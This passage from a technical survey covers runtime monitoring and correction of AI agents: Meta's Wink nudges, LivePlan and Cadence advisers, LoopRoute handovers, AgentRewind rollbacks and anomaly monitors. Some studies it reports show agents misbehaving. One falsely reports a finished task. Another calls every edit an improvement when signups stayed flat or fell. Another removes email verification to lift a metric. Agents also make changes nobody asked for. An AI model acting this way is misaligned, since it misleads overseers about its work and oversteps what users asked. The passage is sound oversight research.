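As in Jain and Vedam's formula for restarts, the first term stands for possible rescues and the second for successes that might be lost. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 doubled the weight on possible harm. Across 300 new runs, the policy rescued 11 and ruined 2, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simple error detector that intervened about as often rescued 6 and ruined none. The policy's success rate was one percentage point higher than the detector's, a difference that could be due to chance.

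### The value of watching a few steps

A monitor can wait after an error before deciding whether to intervene. On desktop tasks, about half of the recoveries came within two steps. If an error persists after two steps, the agent's chance of resolving it falls from 0.548 to about 0.38. With the invented values, this is below the threshold of 0.5, so a monitor that was right to wait at first should now intervene.

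Watching first can be better even when the simple rule favours intervening at once. The table shows the expected gain per error with the invented values, assuming the delay itself does no harm.

| Policy | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never help | 0 | 0 |
| Help at once | −0.34 | 1.20 |
| Wait for the median recovery time, then help if needed | 0.62 | 1.78 |

Waiting avoids disturbing the agents that recover quickly and still helps most of those that don't. It is no longer the best policy in either column if the average harm from the delay exceeds about 0.6 per error. A single destructive action could do far more harm than that, but rereading a web page probably wouldn't. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a short delay did no visible harm. On 93 tasks the agent could normally solve, the extra look raised success by 7.5 points when it came immediately after the outdated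 observation and by 11.8 points when it came one action later, though both figures are uncertain.

Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and investigates further between them. Watching an agent for two steps is a quick test of this kind.

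Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the best time to stop watching for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. Let $p_t$ be the estimated chance at step $t$ that the small model will succeed. The lowest expected cost from that point on is

$$V_t(p_t) = \min\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\; \kappa + E[V_{t+1}(p_{t+1})]\}$$

The first option is to hand over to a stronger model, which carries a penalty $\gamma$. The stronger model succeeds with probability $q$, and a wrong answer carries a penalty $L$. The second option is to take another step, at a penalty $\kappa$, and decide again with more evidence. Another step does not raise the estimate on average, but waiting is valuable because the step can move the estimate far enough to change the decision. Shaikh's test on two small coding models used one fixed threshold throughout, so the benefit of choosing when to hand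 over in this way remains untested on real models.

Shaikh also proves that a policy's extra loss is limited by how far its probabilities are from the true ones. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate ReCoF's output on the agent's own record before using it as $p$ in the rule, because ReCoF's final training stage gives recovered and unrecovered errors equal total weight, as if half of all errors recovered. Its cutoff also maximises macro-F1 without regard to $B$ and $H$.

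ReCoF could still be worth using. With the invented values, helping only when ReCoF predicted no recovery would have gained about 0.5 per error on its test set. Waiting two steps and then helping would have gained about 0.3, if agents recovered as quickly on the test set as on desktop tasks generally.

### Errors that stay hidden

Watching helps only if the monitor can see whether the error is still there. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs on long tasks that often spanned several applications. The six agents included newer models such as GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. When an error became evident during the run, it took a median of 17 steps, and in 60% of those runs it became evident only at the last step. In one case, a user asked Kimi-K3 for their usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, but the mistake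 became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. A monitor that watched for two steps after the error would have had no reason to intervene.

The researchers also had each agent resume its own failed runs at various points after the error, without a warning. At each point, every agent noticed the error in at most 44.0% of cases. Noticing helped little, as agents completed the task in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed the error and 12.2% of those where they didn't.

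These results are consistent with the 54.8% recovery rate in ReInBench, because Hu and colleagues included only failed runs, which leaves out errors that agents fixed before succeeding. But a quiet agent has not necessarily recovered. To catch the mistake in the restaurant order, a monitor would have to compare the items in the basket with the user's order history before the agent paid.

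## Nudging coding agents at Meta

Meta has tested nudges on the coding agents that thousands of its developers use daily. Its system, Wink, reads an agent's trajectory as it works and adds written guidance to the agent's context when something seems wrong. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect in three ways, one of which suggests that nudges nearly always work, while the other two suggest that they help a little.

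### How Wink works

The team began by reading hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "dislike" button, and found three main kinds of misbehaviour. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody asked for. In reasoning problems, it loops, for example by making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. In tool-call failures, it keeps misusing a tool.

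Wink looks for all three during a run:

1. Every few steps (five in one experiment), the harness sends the trajectory so far to an observer, a separate language model with descriptions of the misbehaviours.
2. The agent keeps working while the observer reads, so the developer doesn't have to wait.
3. If the observer finds a misbehaviour, it names the kind and writes guidance, mostly a few things to do and to avoid.
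4. After each action, the harness checks whether guidance has arrived. If so, it inserts the text into the agent's context as a reminder that the developer does not see.

In one session, a developer asked the agent to review code using a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started collecting and reading the changes itself. The guidance repeated the original instruction with the correct settings, and the agent then ran the tool and finished the task.

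The agent doesn't wait for the observer, so a nudge can arrive too late. Nanda and colleagues found that some agents had already recovered by the time the nudge arrived. A harness could reduce this problem by checking that the agent is still misbehaving before it inserts the nudge.

### How often the agents misbehaved

To see how common these problems were without nudges, the team ran classifiers built on Claude Sonnet 4 over about 42,900 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use and found at least one misbehaviour in 29.2%. Agents failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of trajectories, had repeated tool-call failures in 14.02%, made unrequested changes in 6.62% and looped in 5.21%. Loops are therefore a minority of the problems Wink tries to correct. The figures are approximate, since the team accepted classifiers that were right at least 80% of the time when they flagged something.

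A newer, larger model did not misbehave less in every way.

| Misbehaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Looped | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Tool-call failures | 10.99% | 11.08% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Opus followed instructions better but looped about 65% more often. Developers may have given it harder tasks, so this doesn't show that it would loop more on the same tasks. Both models are also about a year old.

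### Three measures of the effect

Nanda and colleagues first measured how often agents recovered after Wink intervened. They had a language model judge 10,554 such trajectories, using each trajectory up to the nudge and the next 15 steps. A trajectory counted as a recovery if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. Agents recovered in 90.93% of the trajectories with one nudge and 79.07% of those with several. The study had no comparison group of agents that misbehaved and got no nudge.

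The second measure does have a comparison. On a random share of live sessions, the team ran the observer in "shadow mode", where it looked for misbehaviour but the harness inserted no guidance. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks in shadow mode, and in 15.14% of 4,168 checks in sessions with nudges. The difference is probably real, but the reported significance test treats every check as independent, even though there were more than five checks per trajectory and one long loop could fail several of them.

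The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day randomised test in which half of the production traffic had Wink. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, a difference of about two failures per 1,000 calls. Sessions with Wink also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. Agents spent 4.3% less time working, but that difference was not statistically significant.

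None of these outcomes shows whether the finished code was better. Nanda and colleagues do not say whether the token count includes the tokens the observer reads. If it doesn't, the real saving is smaller.

### Why the recovery rate is so much higher

The recovery rate includes agents that would have recovered anyway. In the recordings Duan and colleagues studied, agents resolved just over half of their errors without help, though those errors differed from those of Meta's agents.

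The rates also have different denominators. The judge assessed only trajectories with a nudge, while the randomised test averaged over all sessions, including the many in which Wink found nothing to correct. A high recovery rate and a small overall benefit can therefore both be correct. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 sessions get a nudge and 255 of those agents recover, a rate of 85%. If 210 of the 255 would have recovered without a nudge, the nudges caused 45 recoveries, or 4.5% of all sessions.

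The 90.93% is also high partly because of how the study grouped the trajectories. When a first nudge fails, the observer often sends another, which moves the trajectory into the group with several nudges. The recovery rate across both groups was 84.9%. Loops seem to have been the hardest to stop with one nudge. About 71% of the trajectories classed as reasoning problems received several nudges, compared with 37% of those classed as tool-call failures.

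The team checked a few dozen of the judged recoveries by hand and found that about one in seven was wrong. Even a real recovery means only that one misbehaviour stopped for 15 steps, and the agent could still submit faulty code at the end.

In *Sentry*'s 200 paired continuations, a third of the agents recovered without guidance. The guided and unguided runs tied in 101 pairs, and the guided run scored higher in 74 and lower in 25.

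### Why nudges failed

Four members of Meta's team read a random selection of the trajectories in which the agent had not recovered, and assigned each a reason.

| Reason | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the guidance | 37% |
| The agent stopped before finishing | 22% |
| The editor or a tool was faulty | 19% |
| The agent faced a difficult merge conflict | 11% |
| The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

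About 15% of trajectories with nudges ended without a judged recovery, so agents ignored the guidance in perhaps 6% of all nudged trajectories. Better wording might help in those cases, but it cannot repair a broken tool. Nudges may also have caused some of the early stops. Nanda and colleagues noticed that an agent would sometimes end its turn and ask the user what to do after a nudge about specification drift.

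None of the five categories covers bad advice, which was a common problem in a later study. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 failed repairs by coding agents that ran under a monitor. The agent ignored correct advice in only 2.8% of them. In 39.4%, it accepted the advice but carried out only part of it. In 49.7%, the monitor misidentified the cause of the bug or proposed a poor repair. The remaining 8.1% finished before the monitor's first check.

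The two studies may also define ignoring advice differently. Wang and colleagues counted an agent as ignoring advice only if neither its reasoning nor its actions changed. Meta's reviewers may have also counted agents that tried the advice and gave up.

A monitor can make its advice harder to ignore by requiring a reply. *AdaPRA* (2026), a monitor for data-science agents, inserts feedback that the agent must acknowledge in its next step. For each issue, the agent must either take the suggested action or state in one line why it does not yet apply. The agent may still not finish what it agreed to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the monitor keep a checklist and block the final submission until the agent has dealt with every item.

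### Attempts to reproduce Wink

Other researchers have tested Wink's approach on benchmarks, but they had to build their own versions. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports finding no runnable code for Wink or for SWE-PRM, an earlier monitor of the same kind. SWE-PRM uses a process reward model, which judges the steps of a run rather than only its result. The model reviews the latest steps at regular intervals and writes feedback based on a list of common inefficiencies. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) credits SWE-PRM with showing that proprietary models used this way can improve coding agents.

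The table shows the share of software tasks that agents solved with and without an adviser. Each adviser gave guidance or checked for trouble every five steps.

| Study | Agent's model | Adviser's model | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentry* | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 34.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.2% | 26.1% |
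| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 21.8% | 28.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax-M3 | 52.5% | 54.5% |

Some of these gains are far larger than any in Meta's randomised test, but they don't show that Wink would do as well. In the last four rows, the adviser was a stronger model than the agent and gave advice at every check, whether or not anything was wrong, so it could help solve the task in addition to freeing a stuck agent. Where the agent was already fairly strong, as with MiniMax-M2.5, the adviser added only two points.

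*Sentry* tests the closest reconstruction of Wink, which gives guidance only after detecting misbehaviour, but the observer used the same small model as the agent. It intervened in 3 of the 50 software tasks, so the difference between 20% and 18% is weak evidence about the effect of nudges. On simulated shopping tasks, where it intervened more often, the average score rose from 0.170 to 0.264. On website navigation tasks, the score fell from 0.420 to 0.370, entirely because of six tasks. Runs that get a nudge are usually already going badly, so comparing those six with separate unaided runs probably exaggerates the harm.

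### The adviser's ability

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much the adviser's ability matters. The researchers took 223 failed repairs by the small model Qwen3-coder, returned each run to a point before its first change to the source code, and let the agent continue. The conditions differed only in the help the agent received.

| Help before the agent continued | Failed repairs solved |
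|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| A plan from the agent's own model | 5.4% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

Pointing out a possible mistake helped about as little as a plan from the agent's own model. Most of the benefit came from a stronger model's ideas about how to fix the bug. This may not apply to simple loops, where an instruction to stop rereading a file can be enough, whatever its source. Of the recoveries Meta reviewed, 39% were escapes from loops.

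Plans from a weak model can also do harm. Patel and colleagues repeated the procedure with 178 repairs that the agent had originally completed. On the second attempt, the agent failed 10 of them with no plan, 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with plans from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

Warnings without advice have done even worse. Vasudev and colleagues tested a message warning only that the agent was likely to fail. On 30 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, such warnings cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 46.7% to between 12% and 14%.

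### Choosing when to nudge

Liu and colleagues' own system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to decide when an agent needs help. The rules detect repeated actions, unusually long stretches in one phase, and skipped phases, such as submitting a repair without testing it. The harness inserts advice, usually from a language model, only when the agent triggers a rule. In the most serious cases, the harness also blocks the agent's next action.

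Compared with unaided runs on the same tasks, LivePlan and the periodic adviser rescued similar numbers of failures, but LivePlan broke far fewer successes.

| Agent's model | Periodic adviser: rescued / broken | LivePlan: rescued / broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 / 16 | 33 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 / 11 | 38 / 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 / 17 | 21 / 7 |

In one run, the periodic adviser reviewed the agent's progress just after the agent had opened the file with the bug. The adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. By the time the adviser suggested a repair at the next review, the agent had decided to stop. Some of the broken runs would have failed anyway by chance. The comparison also slightly favours LivePlan because it covers only runs in which each method intervened.

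Rules cannot detect an agent that works in an orderly way towards the wrong repair. When Wang and colleagues tested LivePlan on 300 tasks, the agent failed 152 and broke no rule in 35 of those. They also compared LivePlan with a periodic adviser on two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent that does everything through free-form shell commands solved 26.7% of tasks with LivePlan and 34.0% with the adviser. Moatless, which uses a fixed set of tools, solved 35.3% with LivePlan and 30.7% with the adviser. Rules are probably easier to apply when each tool has one clear purpose.

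Scoring each step is not a reliable alternative. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), a process reward model gave steps an average score of 0.489 in tasks the agent solved and 0.482 in tasks it failed. A monitor that intervened whenever the score was low could barely distinguish the runs that needed help from those that did not.

Wang and colleagues' system, Cadence, varies how often it checks the agent, starting with every five steps. If the agent is doing reasonably well, Cadence lets its next action proceed, adds advice and waits two steps longer before the next check. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed action, has the agent choose another, and goes back to checking every five steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the adviser, this raised the share of tasks solved from 17.0% to 42.3%. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the share rose only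 from 48.3% to 53.0%.

Cadence's ability to discard an action accounts for part of its gain. When it could only add advice, as Wink does, the agent solved 35.0% of tasks instead of 42.3%. Varying the interval between checks mainly saved money. With a fixed check every three steps, the agent solved slightly more tasks, 45.7%, but needed about twice as many checks.

A single well-timed nudge may work nearly as well as constant supervision. Patel and colleagues gave agents one plan just before their first change to the source code, when they had usually finished most of their investigation. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the adviser, this raised the share of tasks solved from 50.2% to 65.0%, and the advice cost about $26 for 500 tasks. With an overseer that reviewed their work throughout the run, agents solved 67.6%, at a cost of about $232. The difference between the two methods' solve rates could be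 due to chance. However, a plan given at a fixed point cannot free an agent that gets stuck later, or one that loops before it tries to edit the code.

Old advice can also cause problems if it stays in the context. *Sentry* keeps a collection of lessons from earlier recoveries and shows the agent a few of them only when it detects a matching failure. Keeping the whole collection permanently in the context as well lowered the agent's score on the shopping tasks from 0.364 to 0.296. Wink's reminders are much shorter, but a harness could still remove each one once the agent has recovered.

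## Handing over control and rewinding: LoopRoute and AgentRewind

A nudge leaves the same model in charge and its earlier mistakes in place. A harness can go further by letting a stronger model choose the next few actions, or by returning the agent and its files to an earlier state. Both methods first require detecting that the agent is stuck.

### Rules that detect a stuck agent

Most harnesses rely on simple rules about repetition. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has one of the more complete sets. Its detector examines everything since the last user message and can halt the agent when one of five patterns appears.

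| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action brings the same result | 4 times |
| The same action brings an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without a reply or any progress | 3 in a row |
| The agent alternates between two actions, with the same results | 6 cycles |
| The context overflows the model's input limit | Repeated errors |

OpenHands treats two actions as the same only if the tool, the content of the action and the agent's stated reasoning all match. An agent can therefore repeat the same search many times without triggering the rule if it words its reasoning differently each time. The rules can also halt a healthy agent that is polling a slow build.

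Other toolkits count repeats differently. AG2's *LoopDetector* warns after three identical calls in a row, so any different call restarts the count. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* keeps counting while the agent uses other tools. It also counts five identical calls in a single turn as one, because the model has not yet received any of the results. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls, and any change to the arguments ends the streak. This lets an agent read a long file page by page, but it also lets a stuck agent keep rewording a search that finds nothing. LangGraph, another framework, simply stops the agent after a set number of steps, 25 by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026).

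Repetition can also be correct. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that it had cut off an answer containing an internet address written in binary. The detector had mistaken the address's long run of zeros for a loop.

Progress measures such as the count of passing tests, which Roitman also recommends, avoid some of these errors. In Kadu and Krishnan's *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, five low progress scores in a row trigger a diagnosis of what went wrong. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 35.1% to 75.4% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 88.1%. The system also revises the agent's approach every three steps, so the trigger accounts for only part of these gains.

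### LoopRoute: a stronger model takes two actions

LoopRoute, a system from November 2026, uses a repetition rule to decide when a stronger model should take over. In the main experiments of *Stop Going in Circles*, the default model is Jev, which scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. This makes it fast and cheap to run but poor at planning.

The harness counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. The state includes facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, but not the step number or the history, which change even when the agent is in a loop. When Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same state, the harness discards the proposal. A larger language model then chooses up to two actions, and Jev resumes with the updated history.

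In one task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it first, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When it proposed to examine the microwave for the third time in the same state, the larger model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34, whereas without help it used all 100 permitted steps.

The researchers tested LoopRoute with seven larger models on the household tasks, a navigation game called MapReader and a cooking game. The last three rows of the table are averages over the seven models.

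| | Household | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next-best action in place of repeats | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Larger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Cost saved by LoopRoute, compared with the larger model throughout | 71% | 31% | 46% |

With GPT-6 Astra as the larger model, both methods completed every household task, but LoopRoute cut the average cost per task from $0.46 to $0.05.

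The second row shows that preventing repetition is not enough. On MapReader, Jev alone took 5,462 actions beyond the limit of two per state. Substituting its next-best action reduced that number to 42, yet Jev still failed 38 of the 100 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the helper, LoopRoute allowed 282 actions beyond the limit but failed only 3 tasks. Jev often needed a better plan as well as a different action.

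Repetition predicted failure very well on MapReader. Jev alone solved all 36 tasks in which it did not repeat itself, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. LoopRoute solved at least 97% of the MapReader tasks with every larger model, so the tasks were not impossible. Repetition was a weaker sign of failure elsewhere. When Jev repeated itself, it still solved 14 of 44 household tasks and 7 of 51 cooking tasks. The chance $p$ in the earlier rule for intervening, that a repeating agent succeeds without help, was therefore about 0.05 on MapReader, 0.14 in cooking and 0.32 in the household. This means a takeover was less likely to spoil a success on MapReader than in the household.

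The timing of the help mattered as well as the amount. In a further experiment with GLM-5.3, the larger model took over at random moments, for about as many actions in total as with LoopRoute. With random takeovers, the agent solved 74% of MapReader tasks and 75% of cooking tasks, compared with 99% and 86% with LoopRoute. Each random takeover lasted only one action, which might explain part of the gap. But in a smaller test, LoopRoute limited to one action per takeover still solved 52 of 60 tasks, compared with 53 without the limit, so most of the advantage probably came from the timing.

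The same 60 tasks provide some evidence on where to set a repetition threshold.

| The larger model takes over when Jev proposes an action for the | Tasks solved (of 60) | Requests to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Second time in the same state | 53 | 1,006 |
| Third time | 53 | 833 |
| Fourth time | 47 | 975 |

Waiting for a fourth attempt before acting solved fewer tasks and needed more requests than acting at the third. The sample is small, and the best threshold for a coding agent could be different.

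Handing over control reduces requests to the larger model only if the default model can do much of the work. A weaker decision model, Laya, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute. But its runs needed 1,763 requests to the larger model, slightly more than the 1,740 that the larger model used when working alone.

Handing over control also cannot undo damage. In the cooking game, an agent can ruin an ingredient it needs. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision but only 83 with LoopRoute. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. A repetition rule could not have prevented these actions because each did harm the first time.

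### AgentRewind: returning to an earlier state

When the damage is to files, a harness can undo it by restoring saved copies. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system from August 2026 that lets an agent do this during a run. It works as follows:

1. As the agent works, the harness saves its context and the files in its workspace together, so that each saved context has matching files.
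2. When the agent suspects that its current approach has failed, it asks for a list of earlier points. The list summarises what the agent did after each one.
3. The agent chooses a point and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which explanation proved wrong and what to try instead.
4. The harness restores the context and the files from that point, adds the notes from all earlier attempts and lets the agent continue.

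The harness restores the steps before the chosen point from its records instead of running them again, so it does not resend any network requests the agent made in those steps.

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical data, then catalogue a set of files without changing six that were deliberately faulty. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that could only continue never fully restored them. An agent that restarted got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 new attempts in various ways. With AgentRewind, the agent kept its repairs because it returned to the moment before it ran the cataloguing program. It then used the right setting and completed the task.

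The researchers built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks of this kind, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a checker reports the first unmet requirement to the agent, and a run ends after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The table gives the share of tasks solved on MettleBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks.

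| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

AgentRewind's gain over continuing is large on MettleBench, although its advantage over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance. The benchmark also suits rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 74 of 89 tasks and continuing solved 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

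A more direct test used 50 runs that had already failed five times on the same requirement. The researchers copied each failed run and continued it twice, once with the ability to rewind and once without, asking for a different approach both times. Agents completed 15 of the tasks when they could rewind and 4 when they could not.

The parts of AgentRewind depend on one another. With GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the harness left the old context in place, to 51.2% without the notes, and to 43.9% when it restored the context but not the files. The last two results are worse than the 62.2% from continuing without a rewind. Restoring the context but not the files leaves the agent with a history that doesn't match its workspace, and an agent without notes may repeat the approach that just failed. A harness that can clear an agent's history but cannot restore its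 files should therefore not offer this kind of rewind.

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. Like a restart, it does not undo sent messages or changes to outside systems. It also cannot help an agent that hangs, because the agent cannot rewind while it waits for a command to finish. During the experiments, the researchers had to step in four times to kill commands that were waiting for input, which an ordinary timeout would have done.

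A weaker model may not benefit from being able to rewind unless it is trained to do so. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested rewinding in agents built on the small model Qwen3-4B. An agent trained with a standard method won 54.6% of Minesweeper games without rewinding and 51.6% with it. An agent trained to rewind won 58.8% without rewinding and 63.5% with it. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, rewinding raised the success rate of the agent trained to use it from 76.6% to 87.5%. GPT-5.4 needed no such training on MettleBench, but it received a signal from a checker when it had failed.

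### Cheap monitors and exact checks

Many agents work without such a checker. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each step for signs of failure using simple measurements, such as features of the text, the tools called and the model's uncertainty about its words. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond and doesn't require a second language model.

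The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the measurements at the next step. It then adds up how far each prediction is off:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the size of the error at step $t$ relative to normal runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, a single error of 4 triggers the alarm immediately, while errors of 1 at every step trigger it at the seventh step. The monitor can therefore detect a failure from small, persistent deviations, even if no single step would trigger the alarm.

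The monitor detected 71% of failures at a setting meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. The 71% figure comes from simulated measurements, with the signs of each failure built into the simulation. Results from real agents, mostly built on small or older models, varied much more.

| Failure introduced into real runs | Share detected, across collections of runs |
|---|---|
| Loops | 48–100% |
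| Chains of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Drift away from the goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor also needs a baseline of normal behavior for each agent. When Dubey set it up for Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

Exact checks worked better than the monitor where the task allowed them. In tasks that ended with a calculated total, one program recalculated the total from the tool results and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

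Dubey then used the checks to trigger repairs. The harness returned each failed run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it try again. A second try alone recovered 16% of the failures, which gives a baseline for recovery by chance. Telling the agent which check had failed raised the recovery rate to 45%, and overall success rose from 52% to 73% of runs. Adding the recalculated figures did no better, with 36% recovered.

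Simple feedback seems to have helped more here than in the study by Patel and colleagues, whose coding agents gained little from being asked to reconsider. This may be because the agents made different kinds of mistakes. An agent that has added up figures wrongly can often correct itself once it looks again, but one that does not know how to fix a bug needs a better idea.

Retrying did not fix loops caused by a broken tool, because the tool returned the same bad result. In those cases, the harness could help only by stopping the run, which it did at step 10 instead of step 30.

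### Agents that mistake stagnation for progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (July 2026) tested how well an agent can judge its own progress. Their agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more signups. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated visitors and counted the signups. In each run, the agent made six edits, and one of three judges decided after each edit whether to keep it. Each judge was used in three runs.

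The agent described its edit as an improvement all 54 times. In 56% of cases, signups had stayed the same or fallen.

| Judge | Unhelpful edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The site began with 33.3 signups on average, so it improved even when the agent relied on its own judgement. But most of that gain came early. In one run, the agent's first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three, which added a customer quote and other features common in marketing advice, lowered signups to 91, although the log listed all six edits as improvements.

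The stronger model could read the whole page, but it failed because the files did not show how visitors would respond. When Park and Choi changed the task to one with visible requirements, such as a form with an email field, the same model made no mistakes, but the agent's own judgement was still useless as a filter.

The experiment was small, and the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated visitors behaved, so the 56% figure does not apply to other tasks. Park and Choi also describe a real web service whose agent ran for about six weeks. The agent's own review accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

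Measured outcomes have weaknesses too. In one case, the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, and the signup count rose. This counted as an improvement, although a real business might have gained only fake accounts.

An agent that treats every change as progress has no reason to rewind. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, the checker's repeated rejections gave the agent one.

### What each response needs

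Suppose an agent that prepares invoices keeps opening the same customer's record. A repetition rule can detect this, and a stronger model can take over for a few steps. This requires no saved state, but the harness needs access to a model that can solve the part where the agent is stuck. If every available model would make the same mistake, handing over only adds cost.

If the agent has instead overwritten the price list, the helper's ability matters less than whether the harness has saved the old file. The mistake is also harder to detect, because overwriting a file looks like any other successful action and may happen only once. The harness would need to check the result, for example by comparing the invoices with the original orders.

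If the agent is about to email customers the wrong invoices, the harness has to catch the mistake before the emails go out. But checking every action can do more harm than good. When Zhuang and colleagues had a small model review each action and block any it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. A harness that can restore files could let the agent edit them freely and require approval only for actions it cannot undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

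## Reading and changing a model's activations during a run

Repetition rules, checkers and most monitors rely on an agent's actions and their results. Engineers who run the model on their own machines can also read its activations, which might show that the agent is stuck before its actions do. They can alter the activations while the agent works, too. Both approaches depend on what goes wrong inside a model when it loops, which researchers have studied mostly in reasoning models.

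### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME mathematics competition at six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability it has assigned to that token. An answer counted as looping if the same string of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

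Every model looped at low temperature, and small models looped more often than large ones. At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and one with 32 billion in 37%. DeepSeek made both by distillation, training them to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model. Distilled models also looped far more often than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues regard imperfect learning as a key cause.

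In one problem, the student had to arrange the letters A to L into six two-letter words. It counted the possible pairings correctly but could not find the hard step, so it fell back on an easy one and restated how each word is formed without ever stopping. The teacher made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop.

A short calculation shows how training can produce this. Suppose that the teacher's text takes a useful step with probability $1-p$ and an easy, repetitive step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$. The right useful step is one of $n$ equally common candidates, and the student cannot tell which one fits the situation. Training then leads it to the probabilities

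$$P(\text{easy step}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each useful step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

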